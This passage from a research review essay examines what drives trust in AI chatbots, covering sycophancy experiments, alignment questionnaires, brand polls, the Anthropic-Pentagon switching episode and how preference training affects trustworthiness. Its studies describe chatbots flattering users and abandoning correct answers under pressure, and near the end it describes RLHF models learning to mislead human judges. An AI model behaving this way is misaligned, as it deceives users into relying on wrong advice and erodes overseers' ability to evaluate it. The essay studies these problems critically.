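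*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) fills part of this gap with an experiment that included a neutral chatbot. The researchers asked 500 people in the US to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three chatbots. One affirmed their views, another presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the third questioned their reasoning. All three used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone. The participants saw only the labels A, B and C, and then chose the chatbot they would most like to keep talking to.

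People chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it differed from the others mainly in saying that it understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging chatbot to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to, but they were not reliably more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

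Usefulness does not explain why people preferred the sycophantic chatbot, though those who chose it may not have thought its advice was bad. More than 45% chose one of the other two. The conversations lasted only three turns each, and wanting to continue a conversation is different from trust. Someone might enjoy talking to one chatbot about her sister but ask another about her tenancy agreement.

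In another experiment, with 391 people, the team compared the sycophantic and neutral versions directly. The sycophantic version scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising the person's strengths. The two did not differ reliably on practical advice or new perspectives. This suggests that approval improves people's opinion of a chatbot even when the alternative is neutral rather than hostile, though the researchers measured support, not trust.

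Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had up to 12 conversations with one of the three chatbots about something possibly unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who used the other two. By the end, the sycophantic group was almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the difference in this inclination between the sycophantic and neutral groups, while feeling more certain did not explain it.

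Participants felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, and the feeling grew fastest among those with the sycophantic chatbot. But the researchers wiped its memory after every conversation, so it couldn't have accumulated information about them over that time.

### Questionnaires that count feeling understood as alignment

These results are a problem for questionnaires about perceived alignment, because a flattered user would agree with many of their statements. The Perceived Value Alignment Scale, by Hegemann and colleagues, includes "[the system] can put itself in my shoes" as a sign that a system understands its user's values, as well as "[the system] and I have similar identities". A chatbot that repeats the tenant's opinions could score well on both without serving her any better.

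The part of the scale about what a system does has a similar problem. One complaint that lowers the score is that the system "prefers a different outcome than I do in this context". Suppose one chatbot correctly tells the tenant that her claim will fail, and another encourages her to sue. She might rate the honest one 4 out of 5 on each complaint, which becomes 2 when researchers reverse the scores, and 3 on each statement about understanding, for an overall score of 2.5. If she rates the encouraging one 2 on each complaint and 4 on each statement about understanding, its overall score is 4. The researchers would correctly conclude that she saw the second chatbot as much better aligned.

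One statement, that the chatbot "was able to realize that we had different approaches to achieving the goal", might help detect a chatbot that only agrees. But this statement had the lowest factor loading in its group, 0.47, compared with 0.67 to 0.79 for the others. Factor loading measures how closely answers to a statement follow the quality the group is supposed to measure.

Hegemann and colleagues also describe the Human-AI Companion Alignment scale, a questionnaire for people who use AI companions. It treats agreement with the user's opinions as a form of alignment, along with emotional responsiveness and a similar communication style. This may suit a companion, but applying the scale to a chatbot that gives legal or medical advice would reward sycophancy.

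Sycophancy could also account for some of the correlation between perceived alignment and trust, because agreement may raise both. Hegemann and colleagues did not include a flattering system in their test scenarios, so their data cannot be used to estimate how much of the correlation it explains. It would help to ask people later, when they know the outcome. Once a court has dismissed her claim, the tenant will probably give a different answer to the scale's statement "The outcome mismatched what I had aimed for in this task." Researchers could also ask users separately whether the chatbot agreed with them and whether it understood them, and check which answer predicts their trust.

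### Accuracy and approval

If people reward agreement, a chatbot that resists being talked out of the truth should be less popular. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) tested four styles of chatbot, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The *objective* chatbot had instructions to put accuracy before agreement and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The *soft-sycophantic* one had to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the *hard-sycophantic* one was told never to contradict the user. The *baseline* had no extra instructions.

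The researchers first ran automated tests on all four versions. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the chatbot to accept a wrong or alternative answer. In another, the chatbot read each side's account of a quarrel and judged whether the person giving it was in the wrong.

| Style | Correct on general knowledge, no pressure | Correct after pressure from the user | Sided with both parties to the same quarrel |
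|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The instructions changed how easily a user could talk the chatbot out of a correct answer. Accuracy without pressure was nearly the same for all four chatbots, so the instructions did not make any of them more knowledgeable. (The objective chatbot appears to do better under pressure because the two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions.)

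Then 200 people each talked with one of the four chatbots about stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they "trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM". The average was 3.73 for the objective chatbot and 4.26 for the baseline, and the difference remained after statistical adjustment. Participants also found the objective chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three.

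This only partly supports the view that trust follows agreement. Users did not trust the two sycophantic chatbots reliably more than the baseline, which had the highest average trust of the four. If trust simply rose with agreement, the hard-sycophantic chatbot should have ranked first. Naveed and Fain suggest that the baseline was already so agreeable that more agreement made little difference. When users said they liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed any difference, compared with 65.2% for the objective chatbot. With only about 50 people per chatbot, though, the study could easily have missed a small difference in trust between the baseline and the sycophantic versions.

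The paper's title also suggests a closer link between accuracy and trust than the experiments could test. The accuracy scores came from automated questions, and the trust ratings came from discussions of policy. None of the 200 participants saw the hard-sycophantic chatbot abandon a correct answer in the automated tests, and a policy question such as whether a country should adopt a four-day week has no correct answer. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't say whether people would still prefer the less accurate chatbots if accuracy and trust were part of the same task.

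The chatbots in the experiment also differed in manners, not just in how much they agreed. The objective chatbot was instructed to skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, while the sycophantic ones had to be warm and supportive. The gap between the objective chatbot and the baseline was larger for respect, at 0.78 points, than for trust, at 0.52. So people may have minded the way it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. A polite chatbot that still disagreed might have done better.

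People ended 13.9% of their discussions with the objective chatbot less confident in their opinion than when they began, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, although the evidence for an overall difference among the four chatbots was weaker. The objective chatbot may have confused people or given them a reason to think again, depending on the quality of its arguments.

In a separate experiment, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on two emails, one of them a complaint to a property manager about a noisy neighbour. The quality of the finished emails did not differ reliably between the four chatbots. Agreement did these users no detectable harm, perhaps because most people can write a decent complaint without much help.

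### Experiments in which flattery reduced trust

An early experiment suggests otherwise. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave their own answer before consulting a chatbot. Half used the standard version of ChatGPT, and half used a customised version that agreed with whatever answer they had given. They had to consult it on the first question but could choose whether to on the other two.

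Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it for all three questions and followed its answers, compared with 29 of the 50 people with the sycophantic version. Participants also completed a trust questionnaire before and after the task. Average scores rose in the standard group and fell in the sycophantic group.

The sycophantic version repeated each person's own answer, so someone who followed it would usually end up with the same answer as someone who ignored it. The difference in behaviour therefore mostly shows that people stopped consulting it. This was sensible, however they felt about it, because a chatbot that always agrees gives them no new information.

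Carro also told half of each group the correct answer after every question, to find out whether people objected to flattery or only to errors. Among users of the sycophantic version, self-reported trust fell significantly only in the half who learned the answers. Carro nevertheless concludes that flattery reduced trust whether or not people could check the responses. Participants' comments give this some support. Of the 16 people who kept using the sycophantic version without learning the answers, 15 said its responses were unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them.

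But the flattery was extreme, as Carro acknowledges, and many participants realised they were using an unusual version of ChatGPT. The experiment also excluded 70 people, either because they hadn't followed the instructions or because the customised chatbot had mistakenly given them accurate answers. The remaining participants had therefore been flattered with a consistency that few people would encounter in an ordinary product.

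In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026, first released in 2025) tested the effects of a chatbot's agreement and its tone separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Every version began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. Two then shifted to the person's side, while the other two kept giving arguments for and against. In each pair, one was full of praise and the other was neutral and professional. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed by responding to statements such as "The LLM agent's messages seemed insincere".

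| Perceived authenticity (1 to 7) | Shifted to the user's side | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| With a neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, but less authentic when it gave compliments. Authenticity was linked to trust, and Sun and Wang conclude that neutral agreement increases trust while flattering agreement reduces it. They estimated this indirect effect from ratings in the same survey, so people may also have called a chatbot authentic because they already trusted it.

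Two other results were in the opposite direction. People whose chatbot agreed with them felt less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which was associated with greater trust in its expertise. Compliments also gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which was linked to more trust. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people trusted the flattering, agreeable version least overall. The difference in tone also wasn't very obvious to participants, who rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81.

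The comments are easier to interpret. Of the people who got both compliments and agreement, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". One man used a chatbot that had a neutral tone but was instructed to take his side whatever he said. He did not think that its developers had programmed it to agree, and explained, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

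### What could reconcile these results

The results may conflict partly because Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of the user, while Carro compared it with ordinary ChatGPT. Both results could hold if people trust a flattering chatbot more than a disapproving one but less than an ordinary one. In Naveed and Fain's study, average trust was highest for the default version and well below that for the objective one, which fits this pattern, but they found no reliable evidence that more flattery than the default reduces trust.

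The task probably matters as well. People who ask whether they were right to leave a friend out of a party hope for a particular answer, and approval may be part of the help they want. Someone who asks when Napoleon died usually doesn't mind whether the answer is May or June. She asked because she did not know, so she gains nothing if the chatbot repeats her guess. The tenant's question is a mix of both, because she needs to know the law but also hopes it is on her side.

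Agreement may also increase trust only as long as people do not recognise it as flattery. The neutral chatbot in Sun and Wang's experiment seemed to have been persuaded by good arguments, while Carro's agreed so readily that people noticed. Compliments can make the flattery obvious, as many ChatGPT users found with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. If this is right, subtle sycophancy is more dangerous than the obvious kind.

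In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warning reduced moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect.

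These reductions are small, so a warning seems to have less effect than catching a chatbot flattering someone. People who saw the warning felt just as understood as those who didn't, and it had no reliable effect on their belief that they were in the right or their willingness to make amends. The researchers suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it is flattering them. A user can therefore become a little more suspicious of a chatbot and still go into the next conversation with her friend believing, as the chatbot told her, that she is right.

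Finally, people can lose trust in a flatterer when they discover that it was wrong. Carro's results suggest that this matters, since trust fell most clearly among people who saw the correct answers. Cheng and colleagues' participants had no correct answer against which to check advice about their quarrels. Even when a problem has a correct answer, people who have not yet found it may miss a chatbot's mistakes. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which very sycophantic systems led people to rely more on incorrect advice in problem-solving tasks, often without noticing.

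None of these experiments varied agreement, tone and access to the correct answer together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. If all three matter, the tenant should trust a chatbot most when it calmly agrees that her landlord owes her the money. She might begin to doubt it if it also lavishly praised her legal ability, and she would have a better reason to doubt it if a court rejected her claim. But if the landlord pays to avoid a hearing, she will probably still believe that the chatbot knew the law.

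## The view that trust depends on the company behind the chatbot

On the view that trust depends on the company, a tenant who asks a chatbot about her deposit judges the chatbot's intentions mainly by what she thinks of its maker. The chatbot gains nothing if she loses the deposit, but the company has interests of its own. It chose what to train the model to do, can change the model overnight and may keep a record of her messages.

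The best argument for this view is that a biased chatbot could pass every test a user can give it. Suppose a landlords' association paid a developer to make its chatbot discourage small claims whenever the law was unclear. The tenant's letter would still read well and the advice would sound reasonable. She would have to compare hundreds of conversations to notice the pattern. But she can find out whether the company has sold personal data, taken money from advertisers or broken its promises, and that is almost the only evidence she has about what the company would do when its interests conflict with hers. For similar reasons, Manzini and colleagues made the developer's motives one of their conditions for justified trust.

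*Tech's own goal*, in IPS Journal, makes a related argument about vaccines and genetically modified food. Most people can't evaluate a clinical trial, so their trust depends partly on confidence in the institutions that develop, sell and regulate the product. The share of Americans who believed genetically modified food was safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey thought it was safe. Trust in a product can therefore fall without the product getting any worse. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because people who use a chatbot get some evidence about it every day, whereas nobody can tell from eating a genetically modified tomato whether it will harm them in 20 years.

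### Trust in AI brands

Morning Consult regularly asks people whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". They can answer "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", or say they don't know or have no opinion. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses between 700 and 5,000 of these interviews a month for each brand in each country. Laughlin tells AI companies that distrust is a growing threat to them, which Morning Consult has a commercial reason to say because it sells this kind of data to businesses. The brand comparisons are still useful because the question is the same for every brand.

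Net trust is the share of people who trust a brand a lot or some, minus the share who trust it not much or not at all. The levels below are for US adults in March and April 2026, and the changes are from April 2025 to April 2026.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Change in net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | +21 | −0.6 |
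| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +1.4 |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −2 | −5.5 |

Meta AI and Anthropic have the same net trust, although most Americans have an opinion of Meta AI and nearly three-quarters have none of Anthropic. Among those with an opinion, about 65% trust Anthropic, compared with 56% for Meta AI.

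Meta AI also provides some of the best evidence that people judge a chatbot by its maker. It was the only AI brand that most people who don't use AI had an opinion about, even though they had little or no experience of its answers. Laughlin thinks this is probably because Facebook and its parent company, Meta, are so well known.

Google's reputation may have helped Gemini in the same way. Marketing Brew's *Dawn is the most trusted brand in America* (2026) reports that Google came third among all brands in the US in a wider Morning Consult ranking. But Laughlin suggested that older Google products such as Gmail and Maps had earned trust through "positive, repeated interactions". If so, people trust the company because its earlier products worked, which is close to the view that trust follows performance. Google was already famous a year earlier, so its name alone doesn't explain why trust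 in Gemini rose while trust in most of its rivals fell.

Morning Consult asked the same question about ChatGPT and OpenAI, so the chatbot can be compared directly with its maker. ChatGPT's net trust in the US was +18, twice OpenAI's. More people know the name ChatGPT, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If every American had an opinion of OpenAI, and those opinions split the same way as existing ones, its net trust would still be only about +16.

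Americans were more negative about AI companies as a group. In a separate survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026, Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net score of −14, and only 12% of respondents agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. The difference may arise because a brand name reminds people of a product they use rather than of AI companies in the news.

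News could also explain why trust has fallen while use has grown. The average net trust of ten AI brands rose to about 12 in October 2025 and then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin points out that the fall coincided with reports of deepfakes, layoffs attributed to AI, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. Some of these stories were about companies' actions and others about chatbots' behavior, so the timing is consistent with more than one view of what trust depends on.

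Trust varies much more between countries than between brands. Across 28 countries, ChatGPT's net trust ranged from +80 in Nigeria and +73 in India to +11 in the UK and +3 in Canada. Over the year, net trust rose by 11 points in Indonesia and 4.6 in the UK but fell by 6.5 in Australia. ChatGPT has the same maker everywhere, so OpenAI's conduct alone cannot explain the 77-point range. People in different countries may hear different things about the company, use the chatbot for different things or answer on the scale differently.

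### Whether people trust AI's makers less than AI

In August 2026, Euronews claimed in the headline of *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) that people trust AI's makers even less than AI itself. The article drew on several surveys. Its figures on AI's makers came from a poll in which the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine technology executives. The question was "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026).

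Most of the 1,088 respondents distrusted each of the nine. Distrust ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*. About 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI, 74% distrusted Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 76% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

This does not show that people trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. The question was about named executives, and about responsible conduct rather than useful or honest answers. The published results also don't seem to include a "no opinion" category, since the shares who trusted and distrusted Nadella add up to 100%. Many respondents may never have heard of him, or of Amodei, whose company was unfamiliar to most Americans in Morning Consult's data. If they had to choose, it was sensible to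 answer "don't trust" about someone they didn't know.

Distrust of an executive doesn't seem to turn young people against his product. Gemini was the most trusted AI brand in Laughlin's comparison, even though three-quarters of young adults distrusted Pichai. Jarboe (2026), in *AI Brand Preference Now Splits By Generation*, reports that preference for Claude was nearly eight times as high among Gen Z as among baby boomers, but warns against treating willingness to consider a brand as trust.

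Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) quotes a post in which Amodei called the AI industry's unpopularity "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, with causes that go back decades. He doubted that public relations could fix it and thought "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might. He therefore expects trust in the companies to depend on what their products achieve.

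Polls about the companies give conflicting results. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (Veleonis, 2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,566 registered voters in which negative views of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI exceeded positive ones by 20 to 42 points. Morning Consult's scores for OpenAI and Anthropic that spring were positive. Voters' general opinion of a company may be worse than their trust in it to do the right thing, and people who answer political polls by text message and landline may differ from Morning Consult's respondents.

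The voters thought well of Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, which supports the idea that an older company's name helps its AI products. But while 54% chose Google as the company they trusted most for online search, only 10% chose it for developing AI responsibly. No other company did better, and 59% chose none of the eight companies or were unsure. Pew similarly found that most Americans have little or no confidence in AI companies.

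Politics affects the reputations of some AI companies more than others. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known US companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By 2026 the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's gap was only one point (The Washington Times, 2026). As with the partisan gap in Pew's survey, product quality is unlikely to explain the change in OpenAI's reputation. It probably has more to do with the company's political connections.

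### People who trust the chatbot but not the company

The strongest evidence against the company view comes from Global Dialogues, a series of international online surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public attitudes to AI. About 1,000 people take part in each round. In three rounds in 2025, more people trusted chatbots than trusted the companies behind them, according to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. Chatbots also ranked above faith and community leaders, and below only family doctors and public research institutions.

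The project and others have published several figures for trust in chatbots. The highest, 58%, comes from the fourth round, in May 2025. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of 1,052 participants from 68 countries trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials.

The 50% figure in the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* also refers to people's trust in their chatbot to act in their best interests, but it combines the third, fourth and sixth rounds (March, May and August 2025), which had 3,076 participants in total. If 58% in the fourth round and 50% overall are both correct, the other two rounds must have averaged about 46%. A 12-point gap is large for samples of this size. Trust may have risen and fallen within a few months, or the researchers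 may have changed the question or grouped the answers differently.

A third figure appears in the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, a summary of the year's seven rounds. It puts trust in chatbots at 55% and trust in AI companies at about 34%. The index also describes the 58% figure differently, as the share of people who trust chatbots *more than* their elected representatives. Someone who trusts both equally would count towards the original 58% but not towards the index's version.

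Respondents to the surveys judged chatbots on whether they act in people's best interests, but AI companies on whether they "do what is right", which is a different question. Someone could expect ChatGPT to give her good advice while believing that OpenAI is wrong to use writers' work without permission. Some of the 21-point gap between chatbots and companies in the index may therefore come from the wording. Morning Consult's comparison of ChatGPT and OpenAI avoids this problem and still shows a gap, although only for one chatbot in one country.

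The participants were also probably keener on AI than most people. The project describes its samples as representative of the world, but 43% used AI for emotional support at least once a week. As in the British survey, so many regular users probably make the trust figures higher than they would be for the general public. This would create a gap between trust in chatbots and trust in companies only if regular use raises trust in chatbots more.

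### What "best interests" may mean

Respondents could understand "best interests" in several ways, although it sounds like a question about benevolence. One person may mean that the chatbot usually gives her correct answers, which is a judgement about competence. Another may mean that it takes her side when she complains about her sister. A third may think that a chatbot, unlike the politicians in the same survey, has no career to protect and no reason to lie.

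In the fourth round, 58% of participants trusted AI to act in their best interests, yet most did not believe that it genuinely cares. At least 8% must have held both opinions, and the true share was probably much higher. Few of those who trusted AI can have meant that it wishes them well. They may have thought of the chatbot as a tool that serves its user. They may also have thought that the developer had designed it to serve them because satisfied customers keep paying, which would be consistent with the company view.

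These interpretations matter most when the company and the user want different things. A better survey question might therefore be whether people expect their chatbot to recommend a cheaper product when the chatbot's maker earns money from the expensive one. Someone who trusts ChatGPT's advice on a sore knee might still answer no, and her judgement of the chatbot would then reflect her distrust of the company.

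Researchers could also give people identical answers labelled with different companies' names. If people trusted the same advice less when it was labelled "Meta" than when it was labelled "Google", the name would have to be the cause. The nearest evidence so far is weaker. Among the Edinburgh students, ChatGPT's reputation was only modestly related to trust in it, and Reddit users mostly based their judgements on personal experience.

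### Switching after the Pentagon dispute

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government in early 2026 gave many users a reason to choose a chatbot by its maker. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon. Within days, Claude had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store and some users were boycotting OpenAI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026).

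The clearest sign of people leaving was a rise in uninstalls. Sensor Tower (2026), which estimates app use, found that uninstalls of ChatGPT's US app rose by 295% from one day to the next on 28 February. Between then and 3 March, they averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. The share of users who left could still have been small. If 1,000 people had deleted the app on Friday, about 3,950 would have done so on Saturday, out of around 900 million users worldwide.

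Estimates of downloads are less consistent. Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off* cites figures from another firm, Similarweb, showing that US downloads of Claude rose 69% in a day to 185,510 on 1 March, while ChatGPT's rose nearly 4% to 312,210. But Gülen's *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* (2026) cites Sensor Tower data showing that ChatGPT's downloads fell by 5%. Interest in Claude clearly jumped, but the immediate effect on demand for ChatGPT is uncertain.

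Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute. It was 131st among free apps in Apple's US store on 30 January and spent most of February in the top 20. Digiday also reports that ChatGPT's share of US use among seven leading chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while Gemini's nearly doubled. Other things may have driven people away from ChatGPT. DesignRush's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy* lists worries about quality, new ads in the cheaper versions and a reported $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Donald Trump. Anthropic had also run Super Bowl commercials promising that Claude would not carry ads.

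OpenAI's deal still probably caused many of the uninstalls, given their timing. But users were responding to the company conduct that made the news. Digiday points out that in the same week, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training more powerful models if it could not guarantee they were safe. People who chose Claude because they thought Anthropic put safety first may not have known this.

### What downloads and cancellations can show about trust

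The switching shows that a company's conduct can change which chatbot people use, even when nothing suggests that the chatbot's answers have changed. It is harder to show that their trust changed. Someone who deletes ChatGPT in protest may still believe that it gives excellent advice, and others may have downloaded Claude out of curiosity because it was at the top of the chart. People can also download one app without deleting another, or delete an app and keep using the chatbot in a web browser.

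The dispute does not seem to have greatly increased Americans' trust in Anthropic, based on Morning Consult's data for March and April. The company's net trust in April was only 1.4 points higher than a year earlier, and 73% of Americans still had no opinion of it. The people who switched may have trusted it much more, but they were too few to move a national average much.

Publicity brought Claude new users. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* reports that over four months in early 2026, the share of people who had heard of Claude rose from about 27% to 39%, and the share who actively used it rose from about 5% to 9%. In a May survey of 302 US adults, described in Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, 24% said that Claude "aligns with my values". Claude scored among the lowest of the five brands compared on this and similar statements. This is one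 of the few commercial surveys to measure perceived value alignment directly, and it provides no evidence that Anthropic's stand had persuaded the public that Claude shared their values. But only 32% of respondents had heard of Claude, so if the percentages include those who hadn't, unfamiliarity would explain much of the low score.

The same survey asked what would increase people's trust in AI tools. Safety guardrails came first at 44%, followed by accuracy at 40%, and endorsement by a trusted brand came last at 13%. This counts against a simple version of the view that trust depends on the company, although people may underestimate how much a familiar name affects them.

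Use can also grow while trust in the company falls. Active use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, rose by 1.5 points over those four months, although no leading AI brand lost more trust than xAI in the year to April. Some users may not have trusted Grok, while others may have trusted it but not xAI. To distinguish these groups, researchers would need to ask the same users, before and after a controversy, which tasks they would give the chatbot, then check months later whether those who left had come back.

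## Does trust change when the model changes?

If people trust a chatbot because it is well aligned, their trust should change when its developer changes the alignment. In a clean experiment, researchers would give the tenant one version of a chatbot for a month and a better-aligned version for the next, without telling her about the change, and ask her the same questions about trust each time. Published research covers only parts of this: some researchers have measured what training does to a model without asking users about trust, while others have recorded users' reactions to a new model without measuring what had changed in it.

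### What raters preferred in 2022

The earliest evidence comes from InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare its answers with those of GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors who hadn't ranked any of the answers used in training had much the same preferences.

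The contractors also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Larger models generally have more knowledge, so the contractors seem to have cared more about whether a model followed the request than about how much knowledge it had. This is some of the clearest evidence that people notice and like intent alignment.

However, people can prefer an answer without trusting it. The contractors chose the better of two answers, so we don't know whether they thought either was good enough to act on. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a request for a letter with more requests like it, and almost any letter is better than that. The tenant could prefer one of two letters and send neither. The contractors also had nothing to lose if an answer was wrong, because the requests came from other people.

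InstructGPT was more trustworthy than GPT-3 in several ways. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the source, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers. It was not significantly less biased. Preference and trustworthiness mostly rose together in this case, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether the contractors preferred InstructGPT because it was more truthful.

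### What preference training does to trustworthiness

Preference training does not always make a model more trustworthy. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested four small models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, before and after training them on about 100,000 of the preference comparisons Anthropic had collected. The study measured the models' trustworthiness and did not ask users whether they trusted them. The researchers first trained each model to imitate the answers people had preferred, then applied two common methods of learning from comparisons. The table gives the average results.

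| Quality | What the test asked | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Does the model recognise that an action is wrong? | Better: it missed 57% of wrong actions before and about 39% after |
| Toxicity | Does it continue a sentence offensively? | No clear change |
| Bias | Does it agree with a stereotype? | Worse: agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% |
| Truthfulness | Can it pick the true answer on TruthfulQA? | Worse: accuracy fell by 25% |
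| Privacy | Does it reveal personal details it was told to keep secret? | Worse: leaks rose by 12% |

The results for ethics and bias may have the same cause. In the bias test, the model had to say whether it agreed with a stereotype, and "yes" was the wrong answer. In the ethics test, it had to say whether an action was against human morality, and "yes" was always right because every action on the list was immoral. A model that said "yes" more often would therefore seem both more ethical and more biased. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain the bias result, but they do not apply this explanation to the ethics result.

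The privacy test is also questionable. A user told the model a personal detail, asked it to keep the detail private, and then asked for it. A model that gave the detail ignored the earlier instruction, but it revealed the information only to the person who had supplied it.

The fall in truthfulness seems to depend on how the researchers trained the models. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with a larger model that had already learned to follow instructions, and trained it separately on 14 collections of preferences. Its score on TruthfulQA rose with 12 of the 14, though once by only 0.1 points. With the Anthropic comparisons, it rose from 56.6 to 65.6. Li and colleagues had found that most of the damage to truthfulness came from the first step, in which the models imitated preferred answers. Ivison and colleagues did not train their model to imitate those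 answers, which may be why the same comparisons raised truthfulness in their study but lowered it in Li's.

Ivison and colleagues also found that gains in truthfulness came with little change in factual knowledge, with all 14 versions scoring within about a point of the original model on a test of it. The choice of raters had a larger effect on safety. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena reduced the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes, while training on the Anthropic comparisons raised it slightly. Ivison and colleagues suspect that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

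Other research partly supports the finding on bias. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained its own models, in one case on preferences about text in African American English, and concluded that existing methods such as RLHF are inadequate for reducing bias. This result is weaker than the finding that agreement with stereotypes more than doubled, but it fits what Ouyang and colleagues found for InstructGPT. Training for other purposes can also change a model's behavior. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are more toxic than comparable models that only follow instructions.

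An update can therefore make a chatbot more trustworthy in one respect and less trustworthy in another. If an update improved the chatbot's ethics but not its knowledge of housing law, the tenant would be right to trust it more to refuse to help her lie about the nail holes, but she would have no reason to trust it more about who has to pay for them.

### Answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people believed a model more after preference training. In the experiment, 35 people judged answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students judged computer programs, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. The judges earned more for correct judgements, so unlike OpenAI's contractors, they lost money if they believed a wrong answer.

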